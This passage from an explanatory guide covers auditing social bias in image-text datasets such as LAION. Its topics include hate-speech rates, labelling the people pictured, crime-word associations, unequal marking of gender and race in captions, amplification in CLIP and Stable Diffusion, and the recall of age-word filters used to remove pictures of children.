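The report should also state how many distinct captions and how many websites the hits come from. Ten thousand copies of one video title produce the same lift as ten thousand different captions, but the findings differ because the auditor can trace the copies to a single source.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp CommonPool, a 12.8-billion-pair successor to LAION-5B. They searched captions, and any text inside the images, for a person's full name together with a term for religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Because words like "African" and "Indian" often described places, they read the matches and kept only those where the term described the person, as in "Asian artist". This left 81 entries that gave a named person's race or ethnicity, 42 that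 gave a religion, and 22 that identified someone as LGBTQ+. They treat these counts as lower bounds.

Searching for phrases is an easier precaution. *What's In My Big Data?* looked for racial terms only in combination with words such as "man", "woman" or "people", which excludes black shoes and Indian restaurants. It then scored the tone of the sentences it found, and those with "black" were more negative than the others in every corpus it examined, including LAION-2B-en. However, such a search would miss a caption like "Desi wedding".

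### Hateful text in a larger dataset

A list can't recognise a hateful sentence made of ordinary words, so some auditors use a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score a text. In 2023, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, used one called pysentimiento to compare LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B-en. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, which made 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. For each caption, the classifier gave the probability that the text was hateful, that it targeted a specific group, and that it was aggressive. Their main measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these probabilities exceeds 0.5:

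$$\text{HCR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{captions with any score above } 0.5}{\text{captions sampled}}$$

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292–0.304%) and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en (0.341–0.347%). The paper's headline increase of nearly 12% is cautious because it compares the lower bound for LAION-2B-en with the upper bound for LAION-400M. The estimates themselves differ by 15%, or 46 captions per 100,000.

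Chance can't explain a gap of that size in such large samples, but it is less clear what the score measures. One of the paper's examples of hateful text, which scored 0.967, describes a mistress punishing a slave and reads like the title of a pornographic video. In LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of captions scored above 0.5 for hate when LAION's detector rated the picture unsafe, compared with 0.24% of the other captions. If both rates were the same in LAION-400M, a rise in the share of unsafe pictures from roughly 1% to 1.7% would account for the whole increase. The larger dataset may therefore contain more pornography with degrading captions, but no more hate speech of other kinds.

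The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because LAION used a looser CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset. *Into the LAION's Den* names this as a possible cause of the gap. An auditor could recompute the rate for only the LAION-2B-en pairs that meet the stricter cut-off of 0.3. If the gap disappeared, the looser filter would be the more likely explanation.

The classifier has its own biases. The paper reports no known research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, but cites evidence that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets flag tweets in African-American English more often than others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) shows how such errors can distort a count. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the language-model texts that a widely used toxicity scorer flagged, against 0.7% of all the model's texts, a lift of nearly 6.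 In a rough check of 50 texts, one author judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

Other tools flag well over 0.344% of the same captions. In *What's In My Big Data?*, a word list flagged 0.89% of LAION-2B-en and another classifier flagged 1.09%. The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable than either rate, because the same errors affect both. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people shown in the pictures, repeated the measurement on the full LAION-400M. It also found far more hateful captions than targeted or aggressive ones, but it didn't test whether the rate grows with scale.

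### Queer identity terms and sexual topics

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) propose a routine for auditing how a dataset represents people. It covers who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. In a trial on LAION-400M, they looked at terms for queer identities. The words most strongly associated with each term were mostly other identity terms, which gave little information about how captions portray people. They therefore used a classifier that assigns a topic to each text, and many of the leading topics were sexual.

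The same happened with "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". Díaz and colleagues suggest that the word is connected to a subgenre of pornographic videos. Since sexual topics were not limited to the queer terms, part of the association probably comes from which websites mention orientation at all, rather than from how websites portray queer people in particular. Adult sites have more reason than most to state orientation, as they do with ethnicity.

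The study doesn't show how large that part is. It ranks topics without giving a rate for each term, so readers can't compare the lift for "gay" with that for "heterosexuality". The topic classifier may also react to the orientation words themselves, and the paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy. The best indication of scale is a warning that removing sexual content could delete nearly half of the captions that contain certain identity terms.

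Díaz and colleagues also point out that lists of identity terms go out of date. A list of disability terms written today would differ from one written thirty years ago, and LAION-400M includes pages from as early as 2014. An auditor should therefore include older terms and record the date of the list.

### Other languages and newer captions

These caption audits mostly cover English. Hong and colleagues leave other languages to future work. *Into the LAION's Den* proposes auditing LAION's multilingual captions next, but its classifier supports only three of the languages in them, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which account for about a sixth of those captions.

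Auditors need a separate base rate for each language. Birhane and colleagues (2021) cite an audit of CCAligned, a collection of translated web text, that found pornography made up more than 10% of the material for 11 languages and as much as 24% for one language pair. If captions follow the same pattern, almost any word from such a language will seem tied to pornography when compared with a mostly English dataset.

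Translating an English word list isn't enough either. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so an auditor needs software to find the word boundaries. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) deals with Chinese writers who disguise an insult as a harmless word with a similar sound, such as "spicy chicken" for "rubbish". Searching for every sound-alike finds these insults but also flags many innocent words, especially when the insult is a single character, so the paper's method adds a second step to filter the matches.

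*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks a whole website when the share of its pages containing a banned expression passes a threshold. The thresholds are set to catch as much harmful material as possible, even if that means blocking many harmless sites. That may suit building a clean dataset, but counting the blocked sites would overstate how much harmful material there was.

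Captions written by models need different preparation. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, from October 2026, counts how many captions begin with one of the hundred most common five-word openings. In one set of machine-written captions for Danbooru pictures, 99.5% did. The figure was still 61% after articles and framing words such as "the image shows" were removed. An auditor should remove these stock phrases before looking for associations, or the results will partly reflect the captioning model's phrasing.

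Text counts also find different problems from image checks. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) examined the data used to train LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. A text classifier flagged 892 captions and an image check flagged 7,111 pictures, for a total of 7,531 distinct pairs. Both methods flagged the same pair in only 472 cases, and the other 420 flagged captions came with pictures that had passed the image check.

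## Comparing captions with pictures to see who gets described

Counting words can only find what captions mention. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of a dataset's mechanics are women, and counts the captions that give the mechanic's gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions state it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. If women again make up 20% of the mechanics pictured, their share of the captions that state a gender is

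$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.68}{0.20 \times 0.68 + 0.80 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.136}{0.376} = 36\%$$

Counting from the captions therefore gives 36% women, although women make up 20% of the people in the pictures. To find both numbers, an auditor has to label the people in the pictures and compare those labels with the captions.

### Labelling 200 million people

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues located the people in most of that dataset's pictures. Some links had died by September 2022, but 375.7 million image-text pairs, or 90.7% of the original, could still be downloaded. The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found. The researchers set its confidence threshold low so that it would miss few people. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below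 that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. A person checked 200 pictures and found 82.5% fully correct. Another 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

Three visual question-answering models labelled gender in 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers kept the boxes on which all three models agreed, but used a looser rule for "mixed" because it was rare. They trained and tested a smaller classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, then ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the test boxes and matched 95% of the gender labels that Garcia and colleagues had collected from people for part of Conceptual Captions.

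To label race and ethnicity, the researchers first chose seven categories and searched the alt text for keywords linked to each, such as the names of countries. This gave them a million pictures per category, which the same three models then labelled. The resulting classifier was right on 87.4% of its test boxes.

Two people then labelled 648 pictures by eye. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

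$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p_o* is the share of pictures on which two labellers agree and *p_e* the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race and ethnicity, it averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier thus disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other, most of all over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

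Agreement can be lower still. Garcia and colleagues showed annotators only the part of a picture that contained the person, so that the setting couldn't influence them. Kappa was 0.89 for gender but 0.44 for age and 0.41 for ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues say their figure was higher because they picked their 648 pictures using the classifier's labels. All these labels record how a person looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies.

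The race classifier's training examples could also bias it. They came from pictures whose captions contained an ethnic or national keyword, and captions don't mention ethnicity evenly. If many of the captions that mention Iraq come from news reports about war, a classifier could learn to treat uniforms or desert as signs of a Middle Eastern person. The human check showed a similar problem with gender, which the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

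About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the pictures show both, so a caption usually accompanies people of a single gender. White people appear in about 28% of boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no race label because there was too little information to classify them.

### Crime words and small base rates

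Girrbach and colleagues next searched the alt text for 63 words connected with crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". Their reason was a finding in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) that CLIP sometimes put photographs of men into crime-related classes. For each group *g*, they compared its share of the pictures beside crime words with its share of the dataset, leaving out pictures with unclear or mixed labels. The relative change is

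$$\Delta_g = \frac{p(g \mid \text{crime word}) - p(g)}{p(g)} = \text{lift} - 1$$

so +100% means that the group's share doubled and −50% that it halved.

| Group, as perceived | Relative change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages are hard to compare because the groups differ so much in size. A share can't exceed 100%, so the relative change can't exceed 1/*p(g)* − 1. Men make up 55% of the people labelled male or female (42 out of 77), so their share can rise by at most 83%. If that is the baseline, a 57% increase brings them to 86% of the people beside crime words. A hypothetical group with a base rate of 2% would reach 6.1% after a 206% increase, a gain of four percentage points, though its share could in principle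 rise by 4,900%. White people make up at least 56% of the people with a race label, so even a 22% fall in their share is a loss of about 12 points.

Whether lift or share matters more depends on the model. An ideal CLIP scores a picture and a text by the logarithm of their lift, so a group whose share has tripled gets a much higher score for crime words, however small the group is. A diffusion model draws each group in proportion to its share. With the invented base rate, a crime word in the prompt would produce someone from the small group in 6 pictures out of 100 instead of 2, and a man in 86.

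Labelling errors also matter more when a group is a small share of the dataset. Suppose that 2% of the people are Middle Eastern, 56% are White, and the classifier mistakes 3% of the White people for Middle Eastern. Those mistakes would add 1.7 percentage points to the Middle Eastern share, so nearly half of the people labelled Middle Eastern would be White. Errors spread evenly over the dataset would hide part of a real association, but if the classifier made them more often in pictures of soldiers or police, they would create a false one. The human check used a general sample of the dataset, so an auditor who relies on the 206% figure should have people label a few hundred of the pictures captioned with crime words.

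The count also doesn't show who in the picture the word describes. A man in a picture captioned with the word "arrest" could be the suspect, the police officer or an actor in a crime series. Girrbach and colleagues removed words such as "insane" that do not clearly refer to crime, but kept "battery" and "warrant". The other meanings of these words probably don't explain all of the large differences between groups, because there is no obvious reason for a battery's product listing to show Middle Eastern people.

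They also measured the tone of the alt text with VADER, a program that scores the positive and negative words in a sentence. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of the captions beside men were negative, compared with 21% beside women. Middle Eastern people had the highest rate of the seven groups, at 40%. This evidence is only partly independent, because words such as "murderer" and "terrorist" also lower a caption's score.

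Finally, a model wrote a new description of each person, and the researchers computed the PMI between groups and the topics of these descriptions. Firearms and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, as did markets and food for Southeast Asian women. The leading topics for White people included pregnancy, flowers and ageing, which could apply to anyone. Girrbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. They acknowledge that some of the regional topics may result from how they built the race classifier. Other topics have no clear explanation, such as "volcanic eruption", which is among the top topics for Black women.

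A linear fit to the dataset's gender counts predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in the CLIP and Stable Diffusion models the study tested.

### An audit of faces in LAION-5B

LAION-400M may differ from its larger successor, LAION-5B. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the cleaned release, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part. Only 464,161 still led to the original picture. These pictures contained 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. The programs FairFace and DeepFace estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third program, Emo-AffectNet, labelled the facial expression.

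FairFace classified 57–61% of the faces as men, and DeepFace classified over 70% as men. Both classified 50–60% of the faces as White, and in both sets of results people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. The multilingual part was only slightly more varied than the English one. Both sets of results also had more women than expected among younger adults and more men than expected among older ones, with the shift at age 30 for FairFace and 40 for DeepFace. This matters when auditing age words, because a model could link "woman" with youth from the pictures alone.

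To compare associations between groups of different sizes, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a measure called Ducher's Z. When two attributes *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance predicts, it is

$$Z = \frac{p_{ab} - p_a p_b}{\min(p_a, p_b) - p_a p_b}$$

The denominator is the largest excess that the two base rates allow. Z is therefore 0 for independent attributes and 1 when the rarer one never occurs without the other. When attributes occur together less often than expected, a matching formula gives negative values, down to −1.

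Z and relative change rank the two most striking crime-word results in opposite order. If captions with crime words are rarer than either group, Z is 0.68 for men and 0.04 for the group with the invented 2% base rate, although that group has the larger relative change. Z measures how close the crime-word pictures come to showing only one group, while relative change measures how much the group's share of those pictures differs from its base rate, as a proportion of that rate. An audit should report both measures and the base rates.

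For facial expressions, the clearest associations were between men and anger (Z = 0.42) and between women and happiness (Z = 0.19). The 95% confidence intervals were only 0.02 to 0.03 wide, but they account only for sampling error. Emo-AffectNet correctly labelled 66.4% of the faces in a standard test, and if it tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, a larger sample would not correct the error. Checking the result with two programs doesn't rule this out, because both comparisons used the same expression labels. Garcia and colleagues' human annotators also labelled women as happy more often and men as neutral more often, which supports the finding about happiness. But the annotators may share the stereotype, and their agreement on emotion was only fair (kappa 0.37).

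The results for race and expression are weaker, and the paper's summary misreports one of them. It links Indian people with fear and surprise, but in the detailed results both expressions were rarer than expected on Indian faces.

This audit didn't cover captions, so it can't show who gets described. It does provide base rates, and it found associations, such as the one between women and smiling, that better captions wouldn't remove.

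### Marked attributes

Linguists call a word marked when it carries something its counterpart lacks, such as the "-ess" that "lioness" adds to "lion". They first applied the idea to pairs of speech sounds and later to social groups. According to *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, American texts tend to leave out White people's race but often mention other people's. In captions, a marked attribute is one the writer names because it differs from what they consider normal.

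Every caption has to leave out most of the picture. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that writers seldom mention where the light comes from, what a carpet's surface looks like, or that the people are wearing clothes.

The effect of leaving gender out unevenly, as with the mechanics, follows a general formula. Let *w* be the share of women in an occupation's pictures, and let *m_w* and *m_m* be the marking rates, meaning the shares of women's and men's pictures whose captions state gender. The share of women where captions don't state gender, *w₀*, follows from

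$$\frac{w_0}{1-w_0} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{1-m_w}{1-m_m}$$

If the marking rates are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the mix stays the same, even if hardly any captions mention gender. For mechanics, the fraction is 0.32 / 0.70 = 0.46, so the odds that an unmarked mechanic is a woman fall by more than half.

The figures for engineers allow the same calculation in reverse. The shares of women given earlier (25% overall, 40% where captions state gender and 10% elsewhere) are consistent only if half of the captions state gender. Women in that half make up 20% of all engineers, and men make up 30%. Since 25% of all engineers are women and 75% are men, captions state the gender of 80% of female engineers and 40% of male ones, close to the pattern for mechanics.

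Seshadri and colleagues looked for this pattern across 62 occupations. On average, 59.5% of captions contained gender information, and the more women an occupation's pictures showed, the less often its captions contained words for women. The correlation was −0.458, so the share of women accounts for about a fifth of the variation between occupations. Some of the remaining variation may come from their detection software, which also inferred gender from first names. A news caption that names an engineer can count as stating her gender even if the writer didn't intend to. The name list is also weaker for non-Western names, so some of those captions probably ended up in the wrong group.

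An auditor can measure marking rates without labelling a whole dataset. For one occupation, people label the gender of each person pictured without seeing the captions, and someone else records whether each caption states gender and, if so, whether by a name, a pronoun or a word such as "female". With 100 pictures of each gender, a gap like the one between 68% and 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The auditor should sample each kind of website separately, because a stock agency that asks for every model's gender will have different marking rates from a newspaper.

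### Whether a model exaggerates its data

Seshadri and colleagues traced most of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration to mismatched captions, and their formula for bias amplification shows how the mismatch works. It compares the percentage of women in generated pictures, *G*, with the percentage in training pictures, *T*:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

The first term is the distance of the generated pictures from an even split, and the second is the same distance for the training pictures. A positive result means that the model has moved further from 50%. For engineers, 10% of the generated pictures and 25% of the training pictures show women, so

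$$A = |10 - 50| - |25 - 50| = 40 - 25 = 15 \text{ points}$$

However, the prompts don't mention gender. If the auditor uses only training captions that don't mention it either, *T* is also 10%, and *A* is 40 − 40 = 0. For the same model and generated pictures, the measured amplification is therefore either 15 points or zero, depending on which captions the auditor uses.

The formula ignores the direction of the imbalance. If the training pictures for an occupation were 45% female and the generated ones 70%, *A* would be 15 points even though the majority had changed from male to female. Seshadri and colleagues left such occupations out of their averages.

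For each of the remaining occupations, they compared 500 training pairs with 500 generated pictures for each of four prompts. They used only pictures with a single face where CLIP classified the person's gender with at least 90% confidence. To find captions that resembled a prompt, they turned both into vectors with a language model and took the 500 captions closest to the prompt. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows.

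| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender information | 8.66 |
| Those closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender information | 4.35 |

In another experiment, researchers used the unaltered training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender information. Both values are still statistically significant, so the model exaggerates slightly. This experiment is the best answer to the objection that almost any gap will shrink if researchers keep choosing new subsets of the data.

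The remaining gap of 4.35 points varies with the wording of the prompt. With "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, the gap fell to 1.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With "A portrait photo of", it was 8.72 points. Attorneys were mostly men with the portrait prompt and mostly women with "A photo of an attorney at work", so an auditor who tests only one prompt could reach either conclusion about attorneys.

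Some image generators also rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats the rewrite of a prompt that names no country as the unmarked default, and measures how much more the software elaborates a prompt that names a culture. When a generator rewrites prompts, the auditor should compare training captions with the rewritten prompt, because the image model receives that text.

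### Women who surf and men who are surfers

Naming a person's gender can also displace other information. *Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) used a dataset in which about 30 people each named the same person or object in a picture. For pictures of people playing sports, it measured how often the name referred to the sport, as "surfer" does, instead of only to gender, as "woman" does. Sport names made up 46% of the names for men and boys and 35% for women and girls. For one woman on a surfboard, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer", while for one man, 24 wrote "surfer" and 6 wrote "man".

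Women and girls appeared in 30.2% of these 1,746 pictures. If people use sport names at the average rates, the pictures labelled with a sport name are

$$\frac{0.302 \times 0.349}{0.302 \times 0.349 + 0.698 \times 0.462} = 24.6\%$$

female. The naming habit thus lowers the share of women by between five and six points, on top of the shortage of sportswomen in the pictures. That shortage may be the larger problem. In the Conceptual Captions pictures that Garcia and colleagues labelled, 26.9% of the men were doing sports but only 5.1% of the women, who were posing in 42.8% of cases.

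Harrison and colleagues compared all the pictures of men with all the pictures of women without adjusting for the sport. If more of the men were surfing and more of the women were playing a sport whose players are seldom named after it, part of the gap would come from the choice of sport. The task also forced people to choose a single name. Someone writing alt text can mention both gender and sport, as in "woman surfing", so the effect on scraped captions is probably smaller. It could also be larger, since a writer with no need to describe the picture may leave out both.

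### The unmarked person in CLIP

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training captions, so nobody outside the company can measure marking rates in them. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, looked for traces of marking in the model itself. They gave CLIP photographs from FairFace, a dataset with roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial and ethnic groups. They compared how well each photograph matched "a photo of a person" with how well it matched versions that named a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted a face as unmarked if the plain text scored highest. They repeated the test with labels for gender and for age.

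The plain text was the best match for 47.9% of White faces, compared with 5.0% or less of faces in each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino groups. In the gender test, it was the best match more often for men than for women.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They used two collections of photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and CausalFace, a set of artificial faces generated with race, gender and age varied separately. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the plain text scored higher.

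| Group | Wolfe and Caliskan, FairFace | Hausladen and colleagues, FairFace | Hausladen and colleagues, UTKFace | Hausladen and colleagues, CausalFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9 | 54.1 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Black | 5.0 or less | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Male | 26.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| Female | 15.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 6.6 |

The difference between White and Black faces is large in every column. The gender difference disappears in one test and reverses in another, even though both teams used the same version of CLIP and took faces from FairFace. Hausladen and colleagues left out people under 20 and compared the plain text with only the label for the person's own group, while Wolfe and Caliskan compared it with every label in the set. The gender result seems to depend on small changes like these, so it is weak evidence about CLIP's training captions.

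The simplest explanation for the race result is that the people who wrote CLIP's captions mentioned race much more often for Black people than for White people. Another possibility is that CLIP only weakly links "white" to faces, because the word usually describes a colour in captions. It occurs in 3% of LAION captions, according to Kamath and colleagues, and most of these are unlikely to be about people. But "black" is just as common and ambiguous, and CLIP still assigned a racial label to almost every Black face.

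Image generators seem to have a similar default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a study in which Stable Diffusion's pictures for "a person" most resembled light-skinned men from Western countries.

### What nearly every caption leaves out

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true and how often people mention it. Unequal marking is one form. Kamath and colleagues studied another, in which writers leave out the same kind of information for almost every picture. They searched LAION's captions for words about number, position, time and negation, and read 100 matches of each kind to see how many described something visible. Number words occurred in 8.8% of captions, but referred to a count of something in the picture in only an estimated 1.7%. Position words such as "left of" or "under" occurred in 0.3% of captions and described something visible in an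 estimated 0.1%.

To test whether writers leave these things out because they are hard to put into words, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2 captions included a negation and 2 included something about before or after. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People could easily supply the information when asked. Asking for longer captions without saying what to include produced more of what writers already tended to mention.

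The study didn't cover gender, race or age, but its method would suit them. An auditor could ask one group of people simply to caption the pictures and another to state the apparent gender of everyone pictured. The first group's captions would show whose gender people mention without being asked, and the second group's would show how often the pictures make gender clear. The auditor could then compare the alt text with both.

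Kamath and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained partly on translated captions did no better overall on these four skills, so writers in other languages seem to leave out the same things. Social defaults probably vary more between languages. Wolfe and Caliskan cite the linguist Mayerthaler, who observed that unmarked forms match the typical attributes of the speaker. Japanese captions presumably don't mention ethnicity when the person is Japanese, so marking rates from English captions shouldn't be applied to the multilingual part of LAION.

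## Checking age words

The meaning of an age word in a caption depends on who wrote it. Adobe Stock's guide uses "girl" only for children and teenagers, while the fan-art tag "1girl" seems to cover female characters of every age. Words for youth are among the most frequent words in video titles on large adult sites, which present the performers as adults. A model trained on these captions may link girls with grown women and womanhood with youth.

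### Women called girls in ordinary captions

The habit also appears outside fan art and pornography. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, looked for it in COCO, a dataset of photographs from Flickr. Instead of alt text, COCO uses captions by paid workers, who wrote five for each picture and were told to describe all the important parts of the scene. The workers had no product to sell or search ranking to improve, so their captions give some idea of how people use age words when they are only describing a picture.

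Wang and colleagues checked for four ways a caption can demean the person pictured. Two involve age words, where a caption calls women "girls" or Black men "boys". The others are wrongly mentioning a weapon when the person is Black, and calling Black people animals. To find such captions, they compared the wording with separate labels that people had given the same pictures.

In a sample of 17,360 pictures, 178 of the human-written captions did at least one of these four things. Calling women "girls" was the most common, though the study gives no separate count for it. Wang and colleagues point out that this ranking may only reflect that the dataset contains more pictures of women than of Black people.

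At most 1% of the pictures were therefore affected, but the method probably misses some cases. If the person who labelled the picture also called a woman a girl, the caption would agree with the label and the method wouldn't count it. The figure also doesn't show the share of uses of "girl" that refer to adults, which affects a model most. A hundred captions that call women girls would have little effect among 20,000 that use the word for children, but a large effect among 300.

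Software trained on such captions can reproduce the pattern. VinVL, a captioning program that Wang and colleagues tested, produced 27 captions with at least one of the four harms for the same COCO pictures. The workers produced 178, but they wrote five captions per picture and VinVL wrote one, so the rates may be closer than the counts. Captions written by a model need the same check as captions from the web.

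### How often an age word means a child

The most useful figures come from *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), in which Creţu, Kireev and colleagues studied whether developers can find and remove all the pictures of children in a dataset. They tested more than 20 detection methods, some of which read only the caption. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, and included drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body.

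Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION-400M in which software had detected a face. They agreed on 1,985 pictures, of which 237 showed a child. The researchers compared these with 9,937 labelled pictures of people from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), whose captions Google had cleaned. Of these, 1,675 showed a child.

The simplest method was to search the captions for "child" or "children" as whole words. A longer list had 211 entries. Most, such as "toddler", can only mean a young person, but the researchers also included a few common words with other uses, such as "girl", "baby" and "teen".

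Two measures describe how well such a search works. Recall, which the study calls the true positive rate, is the share of child pictures that the search finds. Precision is the share of flagged captions whose picture really does show a child:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged pictures with a child}}{\text{all pictures with a child}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged pictures with a child}}{\text{all flagged pictures}}$$

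| Dataset | Words searched for | Captions flagged | Of these, with a child in the picture | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Face | "child", "children" | 22 | 13 | 5.5% | 59.1% |
| LAION-Face | List of 211 | 114 | 67 | 28.3% | 58.8% |
| CC3M | "child", "children" | 202 | 178 | 10.6% | 88.1% |
| CC3M | List of 211 | 959 | 662 | 39.5% | 69.0% |

The counts follow from the published percentages, and those for CC3M may be off by one or two.

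Low recall mostly means that captions leave out age words. In LAION-Face, 170 of the 237 child pictures have captions without any of the 211 words. A caption may give the child's name, or mention only the family or the holiday. Low precision means that captions use age words for something other than a child in the picture. This happened in 47 of the 114 captions that the long list flagged in LAION-Face.

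Not all of those 47 captions call an adult a girl or a boy. For example, a news caption about an actress and her new baby might accompany a portrait of the actress alone. The study doesn't sort the false alarms by cause, so 41% (47 out of 114) is an upper limit on how often these captions apply a listed word to an adult. The sample is also small, so the precision has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

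A single precision figure for 211 words can hide large differences between them. In CC3M, 88% of the captions with "child" or "children" had a child in the picture. The long list flagged about 757 other captions, which contained neither word, and 64% of these had a child in the picture. LAION-Face shows no such gap, but the short search flagged only 22 captions there, so its true precision could be from about 39% to 77%. An auditor should measure precision separately for each common age word and each kind of website.

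Nor does the lower precision in LAION-Face prove that its captions use age words more loosely. Precision also depends on the base rate of child pictures, π. If *R* is recall and *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of pictures without a child that the search flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Children appear in 11.9% of the LAION-Face sample and 16.9% of the CC3M sample. The long list's false alarm rate is 2.7% in LAION-Face and 3.6% in CC3M. If LAION-Face had the same base rate as CC3M, its precision would be

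$$\frac{0.169 \times 0.283}{0.169 \times 0.283 + 0.831 \times 0.027} = 68\%$$

This is almost the same as the 69% for CC3M. The two sets of captions differ mainly in recall. LAION's writers mention children less often, but they don't seem to misuse the words much more. Precision may be lower across CC3M as a whole, where only about 7% of pictures show a child. If false alarms are as common among its pictures without people, the same formula gives a precision of about 45%.

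### Filters that rely on captions

Removing every pair that the long list flags would lower the share of pictures that show a child in the LAION-Face sample only from 11.9% to 9.1% (170 of the 1,871 remaining pictures). In the CC3M sample, the share would fall from 16.9% to about 11.3%.

Creţu and colleagues also tried a list of 556 entries, including many words that usually mean something else, such as "munchkin". This raised recall on CC3M slightly, to 46.0%, but lowered precision to 58.3%. Matching the 211-entry list inside longer words added only 1.4 points of recall and lowered precision from 69.0% to 54.5%.

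A language model can use context that a word list ignores. The best one in the study predicted from each caption whether the picture showed a child. Its recall was 58.8% on CC3M and 67.5% on LAION-Face, with precision close to that of the 211-word list. But no model can detect a child from a caption that doesn't hint at one, so about a third or more of the child pictures still went undetected.

Methods that examined the picture did better, with recall of up to 87.9% on CC3M and 86.1% on LAION-Face. Combining pictures and captions raised these figures to 93.9% and 92.4%, so captions are worth using as a second source of evidence. However, the combination with the highest recall on CC3M also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. It used the 556-entry list and matched entries inside longer words, so "lad" matched "lady" and "son" matched "person". Such matches can cause a filter for children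 to remove pictures of adults.

Labelling a large dataset also takes a lot of time or money. The best combination for LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds per picture, and Creţu and colleagues calculate that labelling all of LAION-2B-en one picture at a time would take 476 years. Developers can label many pictures at once, but then they pay for extra computers or for access to commercial services.

### Keeping children and adult content apart

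Confusion over age matters most when a dataset also contains pornography. Developers can remove known child sexual abuse material from training data, but a model may still combine things that appeared only in separate pictures. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this concept fusion. They warn that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult pornography could combine the two in illegal images, even if its training data contained no illegal images.

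Researchers tested the general mechanism with harmless features of adult and celebrity portraits. The training pictures showed either blond people without glasses or people with glasses and another hair colour. The models still produced blond people with glasses. The share of generated pictures showing this combination rose from about 0.1% when training included 750 pictures of people with glasses to 1.5% when it included 1,000.

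Such a threshold suggests that removing most of the pictures of one concept could help, even if some remain. Kale and colleagues agree, but say that the removal would have to be thorough. In a more demanding test with black hair instead of blond, 64 pictures of people with glasses were enough for about 9% of the generated pictures to show both black hair and glasses. The experiment used small models and cropped portraits, and nobody yet knows how the threshold changes in larger text-to-image models.

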